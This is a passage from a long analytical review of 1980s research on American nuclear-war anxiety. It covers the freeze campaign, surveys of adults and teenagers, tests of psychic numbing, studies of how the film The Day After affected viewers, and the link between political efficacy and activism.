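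According to Cortright, the American Catholic bishops did not explicitly endorse the freeze in their 1983 pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*. Wittner is therefore not quite right to include the Roman Catholic Church when he writes that every major religious body except the fundamentalist denominations supported the freeze. The bishops wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to agree at once to stop testing, producing and deploying "new nuclear weapon systems". Cortright describes their wording as identical to the campaign's, but Forsberg also wanted to stop both countries from adding more of their existing missiles. Because the bishops wrote "new", their wording could allow both countries to keep adding them.

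Still, the letter was important, and Maar calls the bishops the "moral backbone" of the movement. Catholics could follow them without rejecting deterrence. Cardinal Terence Cooke of New York, who oversaw the Catholic chaplains in the armed forces, had told them in December 1981 that deterrence was "morally tolerable" as long as the country was sincerely looking for something better. A freeze could count as part of that search. The bishops also reached people who would never have gone to hear Helen Caldicott, and many of those people trusted bishops more than they trusted peace activists.

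### Was it "credible hope"?

The 2.3 million signatures delivered in New York came to about 1% of the U.S. population, and most signers probably did little else. Sandman and Valenti say credible hope drew in "millions" of activists, but that number is right only if it includes everyone who signed or voted.

The timing is a bigger problem for the claim. Forsberg's proposal was no more hopeful in 1982 than in 1980, and 59% of those who answered the ballot question had already voted for Kehler's version on the day Reagan won the presidency. In Berkshire, support rose by about ten points at most over the next two years. Most of the agreement existed before Reagan took office, but the number of people willing to work for the freeze grew quickly afterwards, so something other than the proposal must have changed.

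Reagan's rhetoric and weapons programmes are the most obvious possible cause of the freeze movement's growth. By the end of his first year, according to Maar, more than half of those polled saw him as a nuclear risk-taker, and a third of Newsweek's respondents thought his policies were making nuclear war more likely. A ZNetwork contributor recalls hearing Reagan say "limited nuclear war" and spending that year reading enough about nuclear weapons "to get a masters degree". The National Academies lists five causes of the movement's growth. Four are tension with the Soviet Union, talk of fighting a nuclear war, the larger defence budget and the lack of progress in arms talks, and only the fifth, the proposal's "simple, direct language", is about the freeze itself.

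Once people were alarmed, the campaign could spread so fast because it drew on existing organisations. Quakers and other religious pacifists had helped to publish the Call, and Sojourners credits faith-based activists with helping to create the campaign. Physicians for Social Responsibility and the Union of Concerned Scientists were already giving talks about the danger. A private donor in Massachusetts provided the first money in 1980. But most of these groups already existed in 1979, when they were asking for a unilateral moratorium. They attracted far less support then, and had not managed to alarm people themselves.

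Divisions among politicians and experts gave the freeze respectability and press coverage. Some SALT supporters doubted that a freeze was practical but endorsed it anyway to push Reagan into negotiating. But the movement was already under way when the politicians joined it. Most Vermont towns held their meetings on March 2, 1982, eight days before Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution.

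Hope may still have played a part. Lyndon Johnson had proposed a partial freeze in 1964 and the Senate had asked for one in 1970, but no mass movement formed around either. Frightened people in 1982 could have built shelters or stopped watching the news, but many joined the freeze campaign, plausibly because its demand was simple and it had won early victories. Even the Heritage Foundation, which had strong motives to attribute the movement to fear or manipulation, credited the state victories to "extremely efficient organizing", heavy publicity, weak local opposition and the proposal's simplicity.

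Sandman and Valenti were probably half right. Reagan made people feel threatened, and the freeze gave them something to do about it. Under Witte's model, that combination should produce action. The movement's decline is just as hard to attribute to one cause. Hope faded after the Senate voted the freeze down in October 1983, but news coverage also fell, and Reagan began to sound less alarming. To separate the effects of hope and fear, one would have to compare people who were equally worried about nuclear war and see whether the hopeful ones were more likely to join.

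## How worried people were

Lifton, Macy, and Sandman and Valenti all thought that ordinary Americans felt much more fear or despair than they showed. By the mid-1980s, researchers had asked tens of thousands of people about nuclear war. Most adults said they seldom worried about it, while teenagers openly reported a good deal of worry.

### What adults told pollsters

According to Fiske, most adults did not often think about nuclear war, and even antinuclear activists reported thinking about it for only several minutes a day. In 1983, Gallup found that about a quarter of Americans thought a nuclear war within ten years very unlikely, a quarter fairly unlikely and a quarter fairly likely. The rest thought it very likely or had no opinion. When interviewers asked people how nuclear war made them feel, they named fear, terror, worry and sadness.

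Fiske and her colleagues also telephoned people in Pittsburgh and asked them to describe a nuclear war. The answers contained about twice as much abstract content as concrete, and more about ruined cities and barren land than about people. One person said, "Death. Destruction. Chaos. Survival. Hiroshima." Survivors of Hiroshima, by contrast, talk almost entirely about human misery. People tend to speak abstractly about things they have never seen, and Fiske wondered whether a telephone interview encouraged it, so the abstraction may not be a sign of numbing, or keeping the horror at a distance. Asking the same people to describe an earthquake would help show whether they were unusually abstract about nuclear war.

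Americans' beliefs about survival changed more than any others. In the 1950s about 40% rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, and by 1983 about 70% did. In the early 1950s, 68% expected the military to protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage, and people talked about the food shortages and broken transport that would follow an attack. By the 1980s most did not expect to live to see either. They had good reason to change their minds, since the Soviet Union had gone from a small number of bombs carried by aircraft to thousands of warheads on missiles that nobody could stop. If people had been protecting themselves by denying the danger, they should not have become less hopeful about surviving. This objection does not apply to Lifton's theory, because he thought people could know the facts without responding to them emotionally.

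Some people had other reasons for staying calm. Fiske cites a preliminary study in which two groups reported little anxiety. One group, whom the researchers called romanticists, trusted human goodness to prevent a war. The other, the altruistic fatalists, thought war was quite possible and impossible to prevent, and concluded that they should do some good in the meantime.

The low figures for adults may still understate their anxiety. Women sometimes reported more anxiety than men, and college students more than their parents, but Fiske suspected that some people were just more willing to admit it. People probably find it easier to tell a telephone interviewer that they would die in a nuclear war than that they lie awake thinking about one.

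### Five ways of asking teenagers

Research on teenagers resumed in the late 1970s, after a gap of more than a decade. William Beardslee and John Mack, psychiatrists at Harvard, gave questionnaires to 1,143 students in three cities between 1978 and 1980. Asked what the word "nuclear" brought to mind, one student answered "the world's final demise". Most of the students were concerned about some aspect of the threat. In *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*, Beardslee (1986) acknowledges the study's faults. He and Mack did not choose the students systematically. They asked only about nuclear matters, so the students could tell what the researchers were interested in, and they did not measure how this worry compared with the students' other worries.

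Jerald Bachman's surveys at the University of Michigan did not have these problems. Each spring, his team sampled about 130 high schools across 48 states and surveyed roughly four-fifths of the seniors it selected. The team gave students a list of national problems and asked how often they worried about each. The share of male seniors who said they often worried about nuclear war rose from 7.2% in 1976 to 31.2% in 1982, while the share who never worried fell from 19.9% to 4.6%. The change among female seniors was similar. A list may prompt people to report worries they seldom have, but Bachman asked the same question every year, so prompting can't explain the rise.

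Nuclear war was also one worry among several. The Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *High school seniors reporting that they worry about selected social problems* (1996) gives later results from the same surveys. In 1984, 69% of seniors worried about nuclear war often or sometimes, about as many as worried about drug abuse (68%) or the economy (66%), but fewer than worried about crime (84%).

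In May 1983, John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor asked 913 Californians aged 11 to 19 to rate 20 possible worries. They included nuclear war in the list without revealing that it was their main interest. The death of a parent ranked first, bad grades second and nuclear war third. When the students picked their five greatest worries, nuclear war ranked second. About half had never talked to their parents about nuclear war.

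Other researchers let students name their own worries. Offer and his colleagues asked 356 students in the Chicago area about the problems facing the world. In Toronto, Sommers and her colleagues asked more than a thousand students for their three greatest worries before giving them a list to rate. At the other extreme, Beardslee, Mack and two colleagues held single interviews about nuclear weapons with 31 teenagers around Boston. Beardslee reports all these results:

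| Students | What researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boston area | To talk about nuclear weapons in an interview | All 31 said the weapons affected their lives daily |
| Toronto, 1984 | To rate nine worries | 63% called nuclear war a very important worry |
| California, 1983 | To rate 20 worries | 58% were worried or very worried about nuclear war |
| Toronto, 1984 | To name their three greatest worries | 51% named war and peace |
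| Chicago area, 1983–84 | To name problems facing the world | About 20% mentioned nuclear war or nuclear energy |
| Toronto, 1984 | How often they felt fear or anxiety about nuclear war | 8% said almost every day |

The samples differ in more than the questions they were asked, but even among the Toronto students, answers ranged from 63% to 8% across three kinds of question. These answers are compatible, because a student can sincerely rate nuclear war among the worst things she can imagine yet feel afraid of it only twice a year. Eight percent is still about two students in a class of 25, and roughly another 16% felt afraid once or twice a week.

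Wording affected predictions just as much. When Gallup asked 514 teenagers in 1984 how likely it was that someone would start a nuclear war in their lifetimes, 51% said somewhat likely and 15% very likely. *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues* reports that among 10,720 New Jersey high-school students, half expected a major nuclear blast, but only a quarter expected a nuclear war involving the United States, and a fifth expected to die in a blast.

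Much less is known about younger children. For those under 11, Beardslee had only anecdotes and videotaped discussions, and a later review, *Children's and Adolescents' Response to the Prospect of Nuclear War*, still described research on them as scarce.

### Concern and despair

Researchers disagreed about what sort of person worried. Fiske cites work by the psychologist Michael Newcomb linking nuclear anxiety to low self-esteem, drug use and a lack of social support. But among students in California, the most worried scored better than the others on self-esteem and adjustment.

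Both results could be right if "nuclear anxiety" covers two different things. In *High school seniors and the nuclear threat, 1975-1984*, Diamond and Bachman (1986) found that frequent worry, which they called "nuclear concern", was unrelated to the expectation of annihilation, which they called "nuclear despair".

A questionnaire that adds worry and pessimism together might give the same score to two very different students. One worries about the arms race most days but thinks voters could stop it, while the other seldom thinks about it but assumes that everyone will be dead by 2010. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* reports that concerned students tended to believe they could influence politics, to be concerned about other social issues and to oppose unilateral disarmament. Despair was associated with "acting out" and signs of poor mental health.

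Despair also grew, though less steeply than worry. Between 1976 and 1982, the share of boys who agreed that annihilation would probably be mankind's fate within their lifetime rose from 23% to 35%, and the share of girls from 20% to 36%. In 1982 most seniors also agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

In *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984*, Diamond and Bachman found that students tended to retreat to the position that nuclear war was not imminent. They did not think the young were becoming fatalistic. Powell similarly finds that Americans' expectations of an imminent war peaked in 1982. Believing that war was not close could have been a way to control fear, or a sensible conclusion after another year without one. Diamond and Bachman suggested that campaigners might do better to stress how soon a war could come than how much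 it would destroy. The survival figures show that people already believed a war would be hugely destructive. But campaigners can honestly follow this advice only if they have grounds for thinking that war is near.

### Why the worried felt less helpless

Several surveys found that the students most anxious about nuclear war felt the most able to influence events, which is evidence against the idea that fear of nuclear war made people helpless.

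In the most careful of these surveys, Solantaus and her colleagues mailed a questionnaire, mostly about health, to a national sample of Finns aged 12 to 18, and 81% replied. When asked for their three main fears, four-fifths listed some kind of war. Those who were confident they could help prevent war were more anxious about it than those who saw no possibility of change. In Toronto, most students thought they had no influence over whether a nuclear attack happened. But those who felt afraid almost every day thought they were more likely to have some influence on politics, and they thought more about their own futures. The students who said they weren't anxious at all expressed the most helplessness. The most worried Californians were also more hopeful that nuclear war could be prevented.

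Soviet teenagers were worried but hopeful too. In 1983 the psychiatrist Eric Chivian and his colleagues collected 293 questionnaires at two Soviet youth camps. Nearly 90% of the teenagers found the prospect of nuclear war disturbing, but 75% were positive about the chances of preventing it, compared with 25% in an American sample. Almost all of the Soviet teenagers had taken part in official peace education, so some may have given the answers they thought adults wanted. Chivian later directed a better survey of students at 20 randomly selected schools in Maryland and in comparable classrooms in two Russian provinces. Education Week (1987) reports that the Soviet students again seemed more optimistic than the Americans, this time about the future in general. Chivian thought the difference might reflect how television in each country portrayed life there.

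These surveys cannot show whether worry or confidence came first, because the researchers questioned each student only once. Students who think they can help may find it easier, or more worthwhile, to think about the danger. Worried students may read about it, join a group and become more confident. Or parents who talk about politics at dinner may make their children both more worried and more confident. In California, the most worried students had talked to their parents about nuclear war more often, which gives some support to the last explanation. Researchers would have had to follow the same students over time to tell these explanations apart, and Beardslee was still asking for such studies in 1986.

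The Toronto researchers suspected that the students who claimed to feel no fear might also be at risk. Their helplessness and lack of fear fit the idea of numbing. But these students also showed the least interest in planning their own futures, so they may have been disengaged from much more than nuclear war.

### Researchers with a cause

Many of the people who studied nuclear anxiety also campaigned against nuclear weapons. The Harvard Crimson (1984) described psychiatrists who believed that showing how the nuclear threat damaged children would "galvanize political actions against armaments". *The Scandal of Peace Education*, a hostile article in Commentary, endorsed Joseph Adelson and Chester Finn's charge that amateurs had done most of the survey work and that even the professionals had combined "methodological shoddiness with overt political purpose".

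Mack wrote the opening justification for *Choices*, a teaching unit the National Education Association published in 1983. In it, he claimed that recent studies demonstrated "a significantly adverse impact on the emotional lives of young people". Three years later Beardslee, who had worked with him on the first of those studies, acknowledged that none had shown serious psychopathological effects. Nobody had properly studied whether worry changed how young people behaved, either.

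Researchers' politics can bias a study most when they choose whom to interview and what to ask. That is a good reason to discount the early questionnaires and the Boston interviews. The concern applies much less to Bachman's surveys, which covered many other subjects, and to the Finnish health survey. Both found plenty of worry. Even some conservative critics accepted that worry had risen. Crisis Magazine's *The Children Against Nukes* cites Bachman's figures but goes well beyond them, claiming that American children increasingly suffered from nightmares and depression, and blames adults for terrorizing them.

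Commentary also argued that adults were passing their fears on to children. *Choices* told teachers to admit to their classes that they were afraid of nuclear war, and some of its lessons dwelt on the victims of Hiroshima. These lessons may well have frightened some students, but they can't explain the national trend. Bachman's figure of 31.2% comes from the spring of 1982, and Commentary dates the freeze movement's entry into the schools to that autumn. By 1986 there were about fifty teaching guides, and over the following year the share of seniors who worried at least sometimes fell from 69% to 58%.

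Teenagers in several countries said they learned about the nuclear threat mainly from the media, so their worry probably came from television and newspapers. That does not make it artificial, because children had few other ways to learn about Soviet missiles.

Researchers disagreed most sharply about whether worry depended on class. Robert Coles, a psychiatrist who interviewed children over several sessions, concluded that deep concern was largely confined to upper-class children with parents in the antinuclear movement. Beardslee objected that Coles did not say how he had chosen the children or how many he had interviewed. He also noted that 46% of black seniors expected annihilation in their lifetimes, against 34% of white seniors. But that question measures despair, and students with worse prospects may have agreed with a bleak statement for reasons unrelated to nuclear war. The New Jersey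 survey is better evidence against Coles, because students from different economic backgrounds gave similar answers about nuclear war in particular.

### Could a survey detect numbness?

Some researchers tried to measure avoidance directly. Rabow, Hernandez and Newcombe (1990), in *Nuclear Fears and Concerns among College Students*, gave 288 American, British and Swedish students a questionnaire that included a scale for nuclear denial, and found no evident denial in any of the three groups. A Berkeley dissertation, *The possibility of nuclear war*, tested whether people who tried to escape or avoid the subject felt less distress, and found that they felt more. Avoidance may fail to relieve distress, or distressed people may be more likely to try it.

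Both studies could detect only avoidance that people were aware of. Someone whose numbing had succeeded would report no distress and no effort to avoid it, just like someone who had never cared. Long interviews might distinguish the two, but the existing ones had conflicting results and used unrepresentative groups. The Boston teenagers described constant fear, as Lifton might have expected, while Coles found little fear outside activist families.

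Trends in reported worry test Lifton's idea of psychic numbing less directly. If people numb themselves because a threat is too terrible to face, they should report less worry as the threat grows. American teenagers instead reported much more worry about nuclear war as détente collapsed, and much less once the Cold War was over. By 1996, only 22% of high school seniors worried about it even sometimes. Lifton could reply that the freeze campaign had broken through the numbness for a few years. But worry about energy shortages also followed the news, and psychic numbing isn't needed to explain that. That worry fell from 40% in 1984 to 25% in 1988, then rose to 38% in 1991, the year of the Gulf War.

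Students who were less concerned about nuclear war were generally also less concerned about other social issues. If people were shutting out the bomb because it terrified them, we would expect some of the students who were calmest about nuclear war to be worried about other issues. The pattern looks more like ordinary inattention to public affairs, which was half of Fiske's explanation for why most people did nothing.

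The surveys therefore make it fairly unlikely that most inactive people were hiding terror, though the evidence is weaker for adults because both tests rely on teenagers. The evidence is weaker still for the other half of Fiske's explanation, that people were inactive because they felt powerless. The students who felt powerless did worry less, but many people also had jobs, families and bills to think about, and might have ignored the bomb even if they had believed they could do something about it.

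## What The Day After changed

On Sunday, November 20, 1983, ABC showed The Day After, which depicted a nuclear attack on Kansas, to nearly half the homes in the United States. Physicians had been describing such attacks for years, but mostly to people who had chosen to attend a lecture on nuclear war, and the film reached many people who had not. Researchers questioned people before and after the broadcast, and their studies became the largest single source of data for Fiske's 1986 review.

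### A "bombing run" with actors

The film follows a few people in and around Kansas City and the university town of Lawrence, including a surgeon, a farm family preparing for a wedding, and an airman from a missile base. A crisis in Germany worsens as they go about their week. Missiles launch from the silos and others strike, but the audience never learns who fired first. Afterwards the surgeon works in the only hospital still functioning. Farmers scoff when the government tells them to scrape off several inches of contaminated soil before planting again. Squatters kill the father of the farm family, his daughter dies of radiation sickness, and the dying surgeon weeps in the ruins of his house. According to a closing caption, a real attack would be worse.

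Overpeck's *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (2012), a history of the reception of *The Day After*, traces the idea for the film to Brandon Stoddard, the president of ABC Motion Pictures. He had seen *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant, and wanted to show what a nuclear war would do to ordinary people, without any scenes in the president's bunker. The film was close to a "bombing run" with actors, since its screenwriter, Edward Hume, worked from a book by Helen Caldicott, a short film by Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), and the congressional study that Herbert Abrams later used to estimate Detroit's casualties.

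ABC insisted the film was apolitical, and the network had commercial reasons to keep it that way. The film-makers turned down help from the Defense Department, which wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union, but they also cut a reference to the Pershing missiles. No character takes a position on nuclear weapons. One farmer helps his neighbours prepare shelters, which don't save him. Viewers therefore saw a terrible threat and watched household preparations fail, and the film suggested nothing else they could do.

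### Great expectations

Freeze groups got hold of bootleg copies and started planning around the film in late summer. They sent local activists viewing-party kits with discussion questions, and set up information tables and vigils. PSR's members appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. One new group, the Day Before, borrowed Joanna Macy's language of despair and empowerment and hoped to release "the power trapped behind people's psychic numbing". An activist boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". The film had cost about that much to make.

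Conservatives also expected the film to have a large effect. William Rusher, the publisher of National Review, predicted "ignorant public hysteria". John Corry, a television critic at the New York Times, thought the film's despair could make people passive and more inclined to disarm, according to Mel Friedman's essay in Television Quarterly (1984). David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that it would leave many people feeling hopeless and that it ignored the more important question of how to prevent a war. Sandman and Valenti later criticized the physicians' talks for the same omission. Robert Jay Lifton disagreed with the film's critics. He called it "an act of hope" because he thought hope could not come from pretending that the threat didn't exist.

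Other people prepared for viewers to suffer psychological harm. Powell notes that the National Education Association issued its first advisory to parents, urging them not to let children watch alone. *War of the Worlds Revisited* (Daniel, Wolff and Smith, 1987) reports that the American Psychiatric Association warned of possible side effects and that the Federal Emergency Management Agency took on extra staff. PSR's members cleared their schedules for the following day.

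The publicity helped the film draw tens of millions more viewers than expected. It reached 46% of homes with a television, and 62% of those watching television at the time. The usual estimate is 100 million viewers. GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023) gives more than 100 million, while *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) gives over 80 million. The higher figures include people who saw only part of the film, but even 80 million was about a third of the population.

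ABC followed the film with a discussion on its programme Viewpoint, which about 70% as many homes watched. According to The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America*, the White House had worked with the network to set up the discussion because officials feared that the film would increase people's doubts about Reagan. George Shultz, the secretary of state, spoke first, so viewers who stayed on heard the administration's recommendation within minutes of the film, which had made none. He said the film showed that nuclear war was "simply not acceptable", and that this had been the basis of American policy for decades. Carl Sagan, Henry Kissinger, William F. Buckley, Robert McNamara, Brent Scowcroft and Elie Wiesel then debated the film, and Kissinger asked whether the country was supposed to make policy "by scaring ourselves to death".

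### More thoughts, and bleaker ones

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman also interviewed the same people more than once. Crossen and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. They also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups.

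Nearly all the studies were quasi-experiments, because viewers decided for themselves whether to watch. Fiske's review found the following changes.

| Outcome | Change after the broadcast |
|---|---|
| Salience (how much people thought about nuclear war) | Rose, then faded after several weeks |
| Images of the aftermath | Bleaker on shelter, food, medical care, social order and rebuilding |
| Emotion | Somewhat more worry and hopelessness, though studies varied |
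| Policy preferences | No measurable change |
| Political efficacy | No measurable change |
| Information-seeking | More calls to antinuclear groups |
| Protest to government or the media | No flood of letters or calls |

The clearest result was that people thought more about nuclear war, but it's hard to credit the film alone, because people who hadn't watched it did too. Stuart Oskamp and his colleagues concluded that the media commotion had caused the increase, not the film itself. Feldman and Sigelman found that people thought about nuclear war more if they had read newspaper articles about it or discussed it with others. Some of them may have done so because it was already on their minds. But coverage and conversation would explain why the effect reached non-viewers and then wore off as newspapers turned to other subjects.

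The film's own content probably had more influence on what people expected a war to be like. Fiske's respondents in Pittsburgh had mostly spoken of destruction in general terms, but The Day After showed a crowded hospital and a field that nobody could safely plant. Young viewers and politically inexperienced ones were especially likely to say they learned a lot. Most Americans already expected that a nuclear war would kill them, so they had less to learn from the film on that point, although they became even more pessimistic about their chances and less eager to survive.

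### The panic that did not come

Daniel and colleagues recruited 37 people to fill in mood questionnaires immediately before and after watching the film on the night it aired. Nineteen were at a Unitarian church, and the rest were in a medical school classroom or at home. Average anxiety rose from about 41 to 55 on a scale from 20 to 80. Depression and hostility also rose.

Three days later, 19 people returned another questionnaire, and their average anxiety score was 42, roughly where it had started. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because the people who did not reply may have been more upset. In such a small group, even the rise on the night of the film was not statistically significant. Thirteen of the original 37 were also active in antinuclear groups, so the sample was not typical of viewers.

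The Day After raised men's anxiety by 11 points, compared with 14 for a film of woodworking accidents in an earlier study. (The figures for women are unusable because the paper's text contradicts its tables.) But The Day After raised depression more than a documentary about a slaughterhouse had. Schofield and Pavelchak also described the reactions in their household survey as "depressive in nature", with more passive feelings about nuclear war. A vivid warning may sadden people more than it frightens them, which could matter if frightened people are more inclined to act.

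Worry about nuclear war seems to have outlasted the bad mood. Oskamp's group still found an emotional effect after a couple of weeks. The two results are compatible, because a person can feel fine on Wednesday evening and still be more worried about nuclear war than the week before.

Nobody found the panic that many had prepared for. The hotlines for distressed viewers stayed mostly quiet, and an operator in the Washington area said that people "had a thoughtful reaction, not a panicked one". Some children were upset, but others asked when the film was supposed to get scary. The warnings may have changed how people felt, perhaps in different ways for different people. One experiment suggested that expecting to be upset made the film more upsetting, while Daniel and colleagues thought the advance publicity had helped viewers prepare themselves.

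### Why horror did not change policy views

Many studies tested whether the film changed what people wanted the government to do, and Fiske reports that none found a change. The samples ranged from single classrooms to the whole country, and the follow-ups from minutes to months. A poll for George Washington University found that support for the freeze was the same after the film as before. Abt Associates, polling for Time, surveyed viewers in Kansas City, who had just seen their own city burn in the film. The share endorsing American nuclear policy went from 52% before the film to 49% after it, and the share who would vote to re-elect Reagan went from 44% to 47%. Even if each poll had surveyed a thousand different people, chance would produce a gap of at least three points about one time in five.

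Support for a mutual freeze had less room to grow, because 77% of Americans already favored one. To add five points, the film would have had to convert more than a fifth of the remaining 23%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because opinion on Reagan and his nuclear policies was close to evenly divided in Kansas City and could easily have moved either way.

Crossen and colleagues found one change on the night, a "rally-round-the-flag" effect in Reagan's favour, which was the opposite of what his staff had feared. The people who answered the telephone late in the evening may have differed from those who answered earlier, and Shultz's appearance may have helped Reagan. His approval rating also rose slightly afterwards, but much else happened that month, including the arrival of the first Pershing missiles in West Germany.

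A more basic reason for the lack of change is that both sides already agreed that nuclear war would be horrible. A viewer who finds it more horrible than before may decide that the United States should stop building weapons, or that it needs enough of them to deter an attack. Reagan said the film showed why his administration was "doing what we're doing". The physicians' arithmetic about burn beds could also support either conclusion.

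Many viewers also had no consistent view for the film to overturn. In the Abt survey, nearly six in ten viewers approved of the administration's policies on defence against nuclear war, yet almost three-quarters rejected threatening to use nuclear weapons to defend America's allies. That threat was central to NATO's strategy.

In *When Imagination Defies Television* (1985), Steyaert's team tested 63 undergraduates before and after the film and also gave questionnaires to 316 students who had not seen it. Viewers generally felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards. This doesn't contradict Fiske's conclusion, because a person can dislike the weapons more and still want to keep them. Non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear war, which Steyaert explained by suggesting that the coverage made them think about the subject without the film's grim images. That is possible, but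 one group of students seems weak evidence for it, and he acknowledged that most other studies had not found similar results.

Two other productions make it less likely that a different film would have changed policy preferences where The Day After did not. In the early 1970s, Donald Granberg and Norma Faye studied viewers of Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945, a documentary with footage of the real destruction. The results were similar to those for The Day After. Viewers became more anxious and less eager to survive a nuclear war, but their policy preferences stayed the same. The lack of change in 1983 was therefore probably not due to viewers dismissing the film as fiction.

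A drama with a conservative message got a similar test in 1987, when ABC showed Amerika, a series about a Soviet occupation whose troops travel under a United Nations flag. William Adams, who had helped survey viewers of The Day After, asked people about the United Nations before and after the series. According to the Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987), 49% said beforehand that the organisation was doing a good job, and 50% of those questioned again said so afterwards. Television drama seems to have been a poor way to change opinion in either direction, at least over a few days or weeks.

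Polls could show no change in average opinion if the film hardened views on both sides equally. Fiske argued that salience usually strengthens whatever response a person already tends to have. The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour interviewed two politically active families about the film. The Bartons, who supported the freeze, called it a slap in the face to the complacent and expected people to become "very active and very vocal". The Levys, who supported deterrence, thought it was propaganda to prepare Americans for disarmament.

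### Did it make people feel more helpless?

Fiske's review concluded that the film had essentially no effect on people's sense that they could influence questions of war and peace, but Schofield and Pavelchak's 1989 paper reports that this sense fell. They accepted the polls' finding that views on government policy stayed the same, but complained that concentrating on those views had given the wrong impression, because they thought people had changed in ways the polls did not measure.

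The researchers may disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Many of the changes Schofield and Pavelchak found occurred across their whole sample, including people who had not watched the film. Suppose political efficacy fell from 50 to 45 on some scale among both viewers and non-viewers. A researcher comparing the two groups after the broadcast would find no effect, while one comparing the same people before and after would find a five-point fall. Non-viewers were a poor control group because they had been reading about the film for weeks.

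But a comparison over time can't show that the film or its publicity caused the fall. Sagan had published his article on nuclear winter three weeks before the broadcast, and the Senate had voted down the freeze in October. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles three days after it. Someone who felt less able to influence nuclear policy in December than in early November might have been reacting to these events rather than to the film.

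Self-selection can also distort surveys of the film's effects. The dissertation *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* found that watching the film had no effect, but that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch it. Researchers who surveyed people only afterwards could therefore find that viewers felt more powerful than non-viewers and wrongly conclude that the film had made them feel that way.

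The film probably did not make people feel more powerful, since no study in Fiske's review found an increase. It is unclear whether it made them feel less powerful. Schofield and Pavelchak's survey was well designed to detect a general change, but it was only one survey, and few of the other researchers seem to have found a decrease.

### What people did next

Schofield and Pavelchak also found that people, especially viewers, were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities. Stated intentions are weak evidence of later action, particularly when people have just been asked about nuclear war. Records of what people did show less of a response. ABC's switchboards received about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers. According to Overpeck, the White House received so many calls that its operators needed a day to count them, but nobody seems to have considered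 this a national protest. Crossen and colleagues found no new crusade against nuclear weapons.

People telephoned antinuclear groups, mostly for information. They called a toll-free number shown on television and contacted Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR). PSR later claimed that more people wanted to learn about the issue and help find solutions, though Overpeck notes that it cited no research. In Lawrence, more than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil on the night of the broadcast. This was a good turnout, but the film depicts the destruction of Lawrence, so the turnout there may not reflect the response elsewhere.

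An opinion poll might miss a fairly large mobilisation. If 1% of the film's audience had joined the freeze campaign, it would have gained up to a million people, about as many as the highest estimate of the crowd in Central Park. A survey of a thousand Americans could not reliably detect an increase of that size. But antinuclear groups and congressional offices would have noticed a million new activists, so the film probably recruited far fewer. The studies can't rule out that it recruited a few thousand committed people, who could still have mattered to local campaigns.

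They also can't show much about slow effects. Six months later, the New York Times interviewed high-school students in the New York and Chicago areas. One, about to vote for the first time, said the nuclear issue would be a major factor, partly because of the film. Another said he and his friends thought the film was a flop and soon got tired of discussing it. A few anecdotes can't show whether the film shaped a generation.

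David Craig of the University of Southern California makes a much larger claim in a recent book subtitled "How 'The Day After' Helped End the Cold War", according to the website of KTVZ, an Oregon television station. The surveys show little sign that the film changed what the public demanded of its leaders. If the film did help, it probably did so by affecting leaders themselves, such as Reagan, who wrote in his memoirs that it had left him "greatly depressed".

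### Fear without a remedy

Steyaert's team had predicted that the film would make viewers less willing to try to stop a nuclear war, because it frightened them without showing them a clear way to remove the threat. Witte's later model leads to much the same prediction. Schofield and Pavelchak found that viewers' intentions to act rose, even though they felt less able to make a difference. This finding doesn't fit the prediction and is closer to the later meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, in which frightening messages without a remedy did not backfire.

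If the film had numbed its viewers, they shouldn't have become more willing to act or telephoned an antinuclear group to find out more. The callers sound more like the listener who interrupted the "bombing run". Sandman and Valenti might still have cited the passive, depressed feelings as evidence for their claim about numb audiences, and some viewers in one study did describe the film as numbing.

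The gap between intention and action could mean that the film raised concern but people saw nothing useful to do about it. It could also reflect the fact that most people rarely do more than vote, in which case almost any political television programme would leave a similar gap. Fiske's advice to offer people a believable action was sensible, but the studies of The Day After can't show that it works, because everyone who watched saw a film without a remedy. Some viewers did get one from a freeze activist who handed out leaflets in the living room.

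An antinuclear group, the 800-NUCLEAR Project, had licensed the telephone number in its name and planned to advertise it during the film. In late September, it learned that ABC would not run the advertisement during the broadcast or for 48 hours afterwards. If ABC had shown it in some randomly chosen cities and not in others, researchers could have run a fairer test by comparing the calls, letters and new memberships that followed.

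## Whether a sense of efficacy led to activism

Sandman, Valenti and Fiske all advised campaigners to offer people an action that might work. They assumed that people who believe they have some influence are more willing to use it. Many researchers in the 1980s found that antinuclear activists held this belief more strongly than other people. This could be because confidence leads people into activism, because activism makes people confident, or because people who were already involved in politics tend to be both confident and active.

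### Preventable or survivable

In 1983 the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared antinuclear activists with survivalists and the general public, including a sample in Chicago. They asked people how likely a nuclear war was, whether anyone could prevent or survive one, how much they worried about it, and who was responsible for preventing it. *Perceptions of efficacy and socio-political activism* (Schatz, 1991) reports that they also measured political efficacy with four questions from a standard University of Michigan scale. The table follows Fiske's account of the results, and its last column also draws on other surveys she reviewed.

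| | Activists | Survivalists | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people prevent a nuclear war? | Yes | No | Ordinary citizens can't |
| Would they survive one? | No | Yes | Probably not |
| How worried are they? | More than the public | Not worried | Seldom worried |
| Political efficacy | High | Low | Low |

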